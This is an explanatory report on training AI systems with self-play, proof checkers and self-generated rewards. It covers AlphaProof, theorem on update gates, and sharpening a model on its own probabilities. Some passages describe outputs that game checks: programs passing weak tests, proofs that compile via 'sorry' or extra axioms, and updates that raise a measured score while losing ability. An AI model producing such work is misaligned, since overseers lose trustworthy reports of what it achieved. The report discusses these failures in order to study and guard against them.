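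KataGo's developer had suggested that its weakness came from its convolutional network, which builds up a view of the board from small local patches. In their final test, Tseng and colleagues instead trained a transformer by self-play until it reached the level of top human players. A new opponent still beat it in 78% of games. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and that self-play is a likely one, because a player that only meets its equal may have little reason to explore unusual positions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test an equally strong program trained in another way, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

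Almost all the successful opponents exploited variations on one kind of position, which amateurs can easily learn to handle. The programs learned to handle the variations they met in training but didn't generalise well to new ones. Because defending against any fixed opponent took little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of opponents might eventually work. At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's defeats among the imperfections of programs trained by self-play.

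### What does not carry over to language

Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. Open-ended writing has neither property. A search in Go can calculate exactly what the board will look like after a move. A language model has no rules for calculating how a reader will respond to a piece of advice or whether the advice will work. It can only simulate the reader with its own probabilities, which may be wrong.

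Self-play also adjusts its own difficulty. A player that faces a copy of itself wins about half its games at any skill level, so the results keep distinguishing better play from worse. A fixed set of writing tasks does not become harder as a model improves. The model can invent harder tasks, but then it also has to judge whether they are sensible.

The greatest difference from games is that an essay or a piece of advice has no final position that rules can score, so a closed loop has to use the model's own judgement. In the stone-taking game, this would be like guessing the entry for the empty pile, and further rounds would spread a wrong guess consistently through everything the learner stores. Go has an exact score, yet the gaps in Go programs suggest that high average performance can hide serious failures, and Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder still in open-ended tasks.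 Formal proofs and computer programs are closer to games, because a proof checker or a set of tests can take the place of the final score.

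## Training on proofs and programs that a checker accepts

When a game of Go ends, the rules supply a result for every position in it. A proof attempt gives a learner less to work with, because most attempts never reach the conclusion, and an argument with one wrong step proves nothing. Researchers therefore often train theorem provers in a propose-check-train cycle:

1. The model samples many attempts at each problem in a collection.
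2. A checker tests every attempt.
3. Training raises the probability of the attempts that passed.
4. The updated model tries again, now with a better chance at the harder problems.

The same cycle works for computer programs if an interpreter runs each program on a set of tests.

### How the cycle reaches new theorems

Suppose a model picks a suitable next step in a proof half the time. It completes a ten-step proof about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-step proof about once in a million. With 1,000 attempts per theorem, it has a 62% chance of proving a ten-step theorem and a 0.1% chance of proving a twenty-step one. If training on the short proofs raises its chance of picking a suitable step to 70%, it has a 55% chance of proving a twenty-step theorem in 1,000 attempts. It can then train on proofs twice as long as the ones it started with.

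This only works if what the model learns from short proofs carries over to long ones. When it does, the cycle can prove statements that nobody has written down. Each step may be familiar, but the number of ways to combine steps grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so no training text could contain more than a tiny share of the combinations. The axioms already implied every theorem found this way, so the data-processing inequality does not rule out finding them.

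A correct checker keeps invalid proofs out of the training data, so errors cannot build up from round to round as they can when a model trains on its own unchecked answers. A nearly correct checker may be much worse. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is valid and the checker also accepts 1% of the invalid ones. Of 100,000 attempts, 100 valid and 999 invalid ones pass, so 91% of the new training data is wrong. Training on it makes those mistakes more common, so the checker wrongly accepts more attempts in the next round.

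Running a program shows exactly what it does with a given input, but a finite set of tests leaves most inputs untried, so an incorrect program can pass. For example, a program that is supposed to sort lists but returns every list unchanged passes any test in which the list is already in order.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's methods to proofs in Lean. A Lean user starts from a goal and works on it with commands called *tactics*. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic assumes "P and Q", and another splits the goal into Q and P, which both follow from the assumption. Lean's core, the *kernel*, then checks the complete proof.

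AlphaProof's neural network takes the current assumptions and goals as input and outputs candidate tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the score, which rewards the system for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

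AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove, because mathematics has no single starting position, like Go's empty board, from which all problems follow. The researchers collected about a million problems in ordinary language, and a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translated them into about 80 million formal statements, making several translations of each problem. To train this translator, experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. For problems with an expert translation, AlphaProof then tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the expert's, and the translations it proved equivalent became further training data for the translator.

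The translation model's first attempt was still right only 60% of the time on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. These errors do less harm to training than it might seem, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite piece of mathematics that AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving. AlphaProof chose at random whether each attempt would try to prove or disprove the statement. It concentrated on new problems and those it solved only some of the time, and allowed more search after each failure, up to a limit.

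Successful proofs and disproofs supplied 90% of the training examples in this phase, and the other 10% came from Mathlib, a library of human-written mathematics in Lean. The phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 20 days on 4,000 of Google's specialised chips, and the translations took another 100,000 TPU-days. The final network's first suggestions included much of what search had found, so it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with vastly more search.

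### Training on variants of one problem

If AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it can train on that problem. A language model writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalizations, analogous statements and possible intermediate results. The model then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof runs the whole training cycle on these variants and the original problem. If it can't prove a claim for all whole numbers, it may be able to prove it for even numbers, and what it learns from that may help with the rest.

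The results below are the percentages of problems solved in three test sets. The IMO set contains 258 past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from an undergraduate competition.

| Computing per problem | High-school competitions | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
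| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants clearly helped with the harder sets, but the results in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. The figures therefore don't show how much of the gain a longer search would have achieved without the variants.

With this extra training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Lean checks all three equally reliably, so the gap must have another cause. It may be the supply of problems, since the translator correctly translated 81.3% of the algebra problems in the IMO sample but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems.

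The team also entered the system in the 2024 IMO, under rules fixed in advance. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

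People and pretrained models supplied a great deal along the way:

- about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, on which the network trained first
- about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, which showed it how people use Lean
- the million original problems and the 2,500 expert translations
- Lean itself, Mathlib's definitions and theorems, and about 100 elementary theorems that the team added
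- 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant
- for the 2024 competition, hand-made formal versions of the five problems.

Four of those five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof first tried to refute the wrong ones. Within ten minutes per candidate, it refuted 99% of them for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

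AlphaProof is therefore far from a closed loop, but it generated most of the proofs it trained on in the main phase. This training improved its results on problems that the researchers had kept out of its formal training data.

### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues did without a collection of problems. One language model writes short Python programs and inputs for them, and an interpreter runs each program to find its output. The same model must then infer the output from the program and input, an input that produces a given output from the program, or the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks each answer by running code.

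The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If it always or never solves a problem in its attempts, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a problem it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This encourages the model to set problems near the limit of what it can solve, much as playing against a copy of itself keeps a Go program's games evenly matched.

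Dong and Ma (2025) used a similar idea for theorem proving in *STP*. Their model plays two roles, a conjecturer and a prover. The conjecturer takes an existing theorem and writes a related statement, which the prover tries to prove. The conjecturer trains on statements that the prover could barely prove, and the prover trains on proofs that passed the checker.

Both systems started with trained models. *Absolute Zero* used models trained on enormous amounts of human text and code, and people designed Python, the three kinds of task and the reward. *STP* used a model that could already write formal proofs, and took its starting theorems from existing collections. Chen and colleagues call a loop "zero-data" if it starts from only a base model, even though that model has already learned from its pretraining data.

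A reward for difficulty also does not distinguish useful problems from tedious ones. A long calculation with awkward numbers may have the success rate that the reward favors but teach the model little except how to do that calculation.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Competition problems already have known solutions, but in 2026 OpenAI began to report results on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed a disproof in May of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of the model Astra found the ten results, and people worked with the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

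On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers a different problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems.

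The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists this proof among the results mathematicians have not confirmed.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the collection because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean at that point. Confidence in the rest depends on people reading the arguments.

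The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has stated that its participation does not validate OpenAI's mathematical results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the group as having confirmed the breakthroughs, but the group's own statement is the better guide to its role.

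Mediafax also describes an earlier result, OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AI agents worked on the proof for about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review.

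If even some of these results hold up, language models can derive theorems that nobody had proved before. That would be strong evidence that a model can produce knowledge its training text doesn't state, at least when the text implies it.

The results record what a trained model did with problems people gave it. They reveal little about how it gained that ability, so they do not show that a model can learn to solve such problems by training only on its own outputs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports an earlier claim that a model resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". That suggests the training mattered, but does not show how much of the data came from people, other models or the model itself. People also chose the problems and decided which results to publish.

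The prompts also matter, since a prompt can contain a strategy or a useful lemma. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Engadget, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His caution is about how the model found the proofs, since anyone with the Lean files can check a formal proof without access to the model.

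### What a checker cannot provide

A checker gives no reward until an attempt succeeds. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so a problem it never solves leaves the network unchanged. Reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem also learns nothing when every attempt fails, because every score equals the average. Training on easier variants can make a problem solvable when more attempts do not, but someone or something has to come up with variants that help with the original problem.

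An accepted proof may also prove the wrong statement. Hubert and colleagues found that a widely used set of test problems included false statements and others with contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so if a translator writes that n is both even and odd, Lean will correctly accept a proof that n is prime. A model that trains on many such proofs may learn to spot contradictions without getting better at number theory.

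A proof file can also compile without proving the theorem. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" for missing parts of a proof, and a file may add axioms that make the theorem easy. AlphaProof's final check therefore runs on the complete theorem statement and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof merely because it compiles, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and checking the proofs against them. Someone still has to read those statements, though they are usually much shorter than the proofs.

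Lean also has no measure of novelty or interest. It would accept any correct sum as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that already existed, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. A proof checker could have confirmed that every solution was correct without showing whether any were new. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what deserves evaluation as a problem that comes before verification, and better verifiers do not solve it. Hubert and colleagues likewise regard mathematical taste and the invention of new concepts as open problems for systems like theirs.

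A proof checker can only confirm that a claim about the world follows from its premises. Lean can verify that a bridge will hold a given load if the steel has a certain strength, but someone has to test the steel to find out how strong it is.

### Deciding whether an update is an improvement

Checking a proof is a limited task because the proof is finite and Lean only has to go through it. A self-improving system may need to answer the broader question of whether its proposed successor is better. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic procedure can always answer this correctly.

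The current model, together with the code that runs it, can be treated as one program and its proposed successor as another. A *gate* is a procedure that examines both programs and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". It is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. It has been proved that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

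The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and then does the following:

- if the gate accepts q, it outputs 0
- if the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs that refer to themselves, as q does, exist.

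Moser and colleagues show that the gate also fails at an easier task, which is to search a list of proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains any. The program that generates the list can include one proposal q that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p.

Making the gate random does not help either. If a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair, a deterministic program could try every sequence of tosses and return the more probable verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome q harder to construct, but q still exists.

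The problem becomes solvable if the gate runs each program for at most T steps, considers at most B proposals, and caps the number of steps for generating each one. It can then try every proposal. If any proposal scores higher than p within T steps, the gate finds one that does, and it never returns one that doesn't. The self-referring program no longer works, because it would have to run the entire search inside itself, which takes more than T steps. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

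Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about other programs. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible program, but they stress that it doesn't rule out self-improvement, and practical systems already have time limits. A gate that demanded a formal proof that each update is an improvement would be sound, but they show that it would miss infinitely many real improvements, because no proof system can prove them all.

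The result about repeated updates matters more for practical loops. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks on a test but exceeds the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0. An update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. Its measured score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time falls to nine. After five such updates, its measured score is 5 and it can solve only five tasks. The gate measured the score correctly each time, and the loss involved no deception. Occasional retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but it is an open question how fast such losses can grow when the system adapts to the retesting schedule.

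## Sharpening: training a model to give its own best answers directly

A closed loop without a proof checker or the rules of a game has to rely on the scores the model gives its own answers. Training on those scores can improve the model if it judges answers better than it produces them.

### Why judging can be easier than answering

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes several ways in which judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Some problems, such as factoring, are hard to solve but easy to check. With facts, a model must get every token right to recall a name, but only has to choose between "true" and "false" to recognise it. In matters of taste, people can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

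The difference is especially large when the score is the response's own probability. A model can compute the probability of a given response in one pass over the text. Comparing all possible responses to find the most probable one would mean checking about 10^94 candidates, even if responses were only 20 tokens long and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so a method that was always fast would also give a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

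Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage of judging over answering. Let J(f) be the average quality of the responses from a model f, such as the share that are correct. A judge g gives each response a weight w, for example 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Reweighting the model's responses gives the distribution

f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y),

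and the *generation-verification gap* is the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

In a closed loop, f and g are the same model. Suppose the model answers correctly 40% of the time and, when judging its answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are correct, and the gap from the original 40% is 24 percentage points. If it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however confident it was in its judgments.

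Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from models in seven families and had each model judge its own responses. On two sets of mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing under nearly every method of judging, although they could solve some of the problems. Larger models did gain. When they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, their gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train them.

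An easy check doesn't help a model that can't carry it out. Song and colleagues also tested models on 288 small sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid, where checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing from filtering.

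After filtering, the model learns from the remaining responses, and its accuracy rises by at least the gap minus whatever it fails to copy. Accuracy can rise by more than the gap for reasons unrelated to judging. In one experiment, this happened to two models in the first round because fine-tuning had taught them to put the final answer in the format the test required. A higher benchmark score after self-training is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless the researchers have ruled out gains from formatting.

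### A definition of a sharpened model

Huang and colleagues study the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x).

Let y*(x) be the response with the highest probability for the prompt x. A new model π̂ is *(ε, δ)-sharpened* if

P_x[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where P_x is the probability over randomly chosen prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the new model has to give the base model's most probable response at least 90% of the time, on at least 95% of prompts. Nothing in the definition requires that response to be correct. Huang and colleagues treat the link between high self-reward and good performance as a separate claim, which only experiments can support.

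One way to sharpen a model is to sample N responses to each prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on it. Suppose the most probable answer to a question has a probability of 1%, and 990 other answers have a probability of 0.1% each. The most probable answer becomes the training target whenever it is among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

| Samples per prompt | Chance that the top answer becomes the training target |
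|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 69 | 50.0% |
| 299 | 95.0% |
| 459 | 99.0% |

An answer with probability p needs about (1/p) · ln(1/δ) samples to appear with probability 1 − δ. For example, an answer with a probability of 1% needs 459 samples to have a 99% chance of appearing. A user could draw that many samples every time and pick the most probable. Fine-tuning moves this work into training, so the new model gives the answer on its first attempt.

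### Why one half is enough

Training only has to raise the top answer's probability above one half, not to 99%. *Greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random, is then certain to find that answer.

To see why, take any token in the top response. The probability that the model produces the response up to and including that token is at least the probability of the whole response, which is more than one half. The token's probability given the tokens before it is at least as high. All other tokens together then have less than one half, so greedy decoding chooses the right token at every step. In the example, 69 samples per prompt are just enough to raise the top response's probability above one half, if the fine-tuned model copies its training targets exactly.

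Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response when that response has a probability below one half. Suppose one response starts with the token "a" and has a probability of 0.4, and three others start with "b" and have a probability of 0.2 each. Greedy decoding picks "b" first, because those three responses have a combined probability of 0.6, and it can then no longer produce the response that starts with "a".

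### How many samples sharpening needs

Different prompts need different numbers of samples. Huang and colleagues summarise this in a *coverage coefficient*:

C_cov = E_x[ 1 / π(y*(x) | x) ].

C_cov is the average number of samples it takes for the top response to appear. It is 100 if that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt. A few prompts on which the top response is very unlikely can dominate the average. If the top response has a probability of one half on 99% of prompts but one in a million on the rest, C_cov is about 10,000.

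Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that learns about the base model only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities. Let Π be the set of models the learner chooses from and m the total number of responses it samples. For some sets of models with a coverage coefficient of at most about C, any method that raises the top response above one half on all but a fraction ε of prompts needs

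m ≳ C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))),

where ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". Fine-tuning on the best of N samples succeeds, except with a small probability ρ, when

m = O( C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²) ).

For a fixed δ, the two expressions match apart from logarithmic factors, so in the worst case no method of this type can do much better than best-of-N fine-tuning.

The second expression is the number of samples per prompt times the number of prompts. At most a fraction ε of prompts can have an average waiting time longer than C_cov/ε, because otherwise the overall average would exceed C_cov. About (C_cov/ε) · log(1/δ) samples per prompt are therefore enough for the rest. The learner also needs about log|Π|/(δε) different prompts to learn a rule that carries over to new ones.

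Drawing the same number of samples for easy and hard prompts is wasteful. If the best response so far has a probability of 20%, any better one must be at least as probable, and would almost certainly have appeared within 30 samples. Huang and colleagues show that adjusting the number of samples to each prompt reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The coverage requirement is severe for long responses. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 2 in 10^14. Huang and colleagues therefore also give a weaker definition that accepts nearly optimal responses. They suggest that coverage is good in practice, because models often produce a correct answer within 50 samples. But there may be thousands of ways to write a correct answer, while C_cov concerns one particular text. Sampling 50 long responses will rarely find the most probable one, so practical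 experiments test a weaker kind of sharpening than the theorems describe.

### Sharpening by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm can use all the scores instead of only the best one in each batch. Huang and colleagues consider training that maximises

E[log π(y | x)] − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π),

where the average is over responses from the new model π̂, and KL is a penalty that grows as π̂ moves away from the base model π. The exact solution multiplies each probability by exp(log π / β), which gives

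π̂(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

If β is 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example with one answer at 1% and 990 at 0.1%, this raises the top answer to 9.2%. With β = 1/2, training cubes the probabilities instead, and the top answer reaches 50.3%, which is enough for greedy decoding to return it. With β = 1/3, it reaches 91%.

This method has difficulty when the leading answers are almost equally likely. If the top two have probabilities of 1% and 0.99%, the fourth power still leaves them almost equal. Best-of-N sampling chooses the likelier one as soon as both have appeared, however small its lead. The guarantee for reinforcement learning therefore requires the top response to lead by some minimum margin, and the number of samples needed grows as that margin shrinks.

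Reinforcement learning can avoid the coverage requirement because it can sample from the updated model, which may already give a good response much more probability than the base model did. Huang and colleagues prove that the right kind of exploration needs no coverage for a simple class of models, in which a fixed list of numerical features determines each response's score. For these models, best-of-N fine-tuning can need exponentially many samples. They describe this example as stylised, and it is not known how far the advantage extends to real language models.

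### Experiments with the model's own probabilities

Huang and colleagues first tested selection without training. They drew 50 responses to each question from seven models, including GPT-3.5 and four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, and kept the most probable response. The six sets of questions covered school and competition mathematics, logical inference, biology, physics and chemistry. Selection beat ordinary sampling for every model on every set. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one set and every set had at least one model that improved, but some combinations of model and set got worse.

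They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses.

| Model | Task | Accuracy gain relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Logical inference (ProntoQA) | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 8.9% |

The fine-tuned models gave a single sampled response per question, so they had gained at least part of the benefit of drawing 50. But these are favourable cases, because the researchers chose combinations in which selection had already worked well and reported the best version from each training run. Choosing the best version by accuracy requires the right answers, which adds a small external signal. This matters most for Mistral-7B, whose performance fell sharply at first and took about 90% of the training steps to recover. All the models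 had also already been trained to follow instructions, so their probabilities may reflect human feedback.

Selection worked badly when the model was weak at the task, because its probabilities were then only weakly related to correctness. It also worked badly when it favored short responses. For example, GPT-3.5's most probable responses to school mathematics problems tended to leave out the reasoning it needed to solve them.

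Two other self-rewards generally produced larger gains. One divides the log-probability by the response's length. The other adds up the probabilities of all responses that reach the same final answer, a total that a majority vote estimates. The model's "best" answer depends on which score the developer chooses. Suppose a model has 100 different derivations of the right answer, each with a probability of 0.5%, and one stock response with a wrong answer and a probability of 2%. Scoring each response separately selects the stock response, but adding up probabilities by final answer selects the right answer, which has a total of 50%.

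### Sampling as if the model were sharper

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how much sharpening could achieve without training. Their method, *power sampling*, is meant to draw responses with probability proportional to π(y | x)^α. When α = 1 + 1/β, this is also the target distribution of reinforcement learning.

Developers commonly sharpen a model's output by lowering its *temperature*, which raises the probability of each next token to a power. This differs from power sampling, which raises the probability of the whole response to a power. Suppose a model has four possible responses, one that starts with "a" and has a probability of 0.4, and three that start with "b" and have a probability of 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.16 for the first and 0.04 for each of the others, so the first has a 57% chance after rescaling. Squaring the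 probabilities of the first token gives 0.16 for "a" and 0.36 for "b", so the first response's chance falls to 31%. Low temperature favours tokens with many less probable continuations, whereas power sampling favours tokens that lead to at least one very probable response.

Nobody can calculate the powers of all possible responses, so Karan and Du use a method from statistics called Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The algorithm picks a random position in the current response y, generates everything after it again, and compares the new version y′ with the old one. If the replacement text comes from the unmodified model, the algorithm accepts it with probability

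min(1, (π(y′ | x) / π(y | x))^(α − 1)).

The method always accepts a more probable version. With α = 4, it has a one-in-eight chance of accepting a version that is half as probable, which helps it avoid getting stuck. In experiments, Karan and Du generated replacements at a low temperature and corrected the formula for this. They extended each response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten replacement steps per block, which required generating nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

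They compared the results with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on marked answers to competition mathematics problems. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
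| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, without using any marked answers. But low-temperature sampling, an existing method, alone produced about three quarters of the improvement over ordinary sampling in both mathematics and programming.

In the paper's most dramatic comparison, Phi-3.5-mini solved 73.2% of the programming problems with power sampling and only 13.4% after reinforcement learning. But the model had solved 21.3% before the reinforcement learning, so training on mathematics had made its programming worse. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this model's most probable programs are often correct, but it shows little about what reinforcement learning can achieve in programming.

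### Sharpening compared with task rewards

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tests two rewards with the same reinforcement learning procedure. One is the response's log-probability under the base model. The other is an external signal, a *task reward* for matching the known answer to a mathematics problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

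| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 |
| Log-probability reward, best version | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 |
| Log-probability reward, end of training | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Task reward, end of training | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 |

Training on log-probability helped at first and then ruined all three models. Their self-reward kept rising while their accuracy fell, so the failure came from the objective rather than the algorithm optimizing it.

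Length was the main cause. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short responses tend to score higher. Five tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of 17%, while a careful derivation of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each has only 13%, even though each of its tokens is much more probable. Responses therefore lose more of their reasoning as the algorithm maximises this score more thoroughly.

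Mittal and colleagues confirmed this by scoring all responses at the same fixed length. Qwen2.5-3B then finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. Both scored higher than their base models but lower than the versions trained with the task reward.

This may also explain why weaker searches for probable responses did well. *Beam search* keeps a few of the most probable partial responses and extends them step by step. Keeping only four, Qwen2.5-3B reached 69.2% on MATH500, more than with the task reward. Mittal and colleagues conclude that such methods help because they lack the computing power to find the most probable response.

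Their own results suggest that a mild form of training has a similar advantage. After training towards π^1.25 instead of the single most probable response, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 61.7% and Qwen3-4B at 35.2% on AIME 2024, both clearly above the base model. These figures come from the end of training, so no marked answers were needed to decide when to stop. Llama-3.2-3B barely changed, at 38.5%. Training towards π^4 made all three models much worse. The instability therefore comes from strongly sharpening responses of variable length, and a loop that sharpens gently may avoid it. The best exponent still has to be chosen, and using test results to choose it lets in a little outside information.

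Power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and on two other hard sets. This seems to contradict Karan and Du, but part of the shortfall probably comes from the implementation. With α = 1, power sampling should reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, but in these tests it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, while the base model scored 29.5%. Raising α from 1 to 4 improved power sampling's accuracy by five points.

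The comparison with the task reward is more reliable. Training with the task reward beat log-probability training at the end of every run, and on the hard problems it also beat the best version of the model from log-probability training. A task reward can make a correct response more probable than a wrong one that was initially more probable, which sharpening with the model's own probabilities cannot do.

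### When the most probable answer is a common mistake

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Suppose a model gives the common mistake a probability of 0.6, the right answer 0.3, and another wrong answer 0.1. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives the mistake 94% and the right answer 6%, and full sharpening would reduce the right answer's probability to zero.

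Average accuracy can rise at the same time. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 60 of 100 questions, and the other 40 resemble the bat-and-ball question. If it samples its answers, it gets 48 right on average, 36 from the first group and 12 from the second. After full sharpening, it gets 60 right, all from the first group, and no longer gets any of the second group right.

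Sharpening improves average accuracy whenever the model's most probable answer is right more often than a sampled one. This is true if the model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct, as in the coin example, where accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. But even when average accuracy improves, accuracy can still fall on a subject where the training text repeats a popular error.

The lost answers could have been valuable to a later loop with a checker, which can only accept answers that the model still produces.

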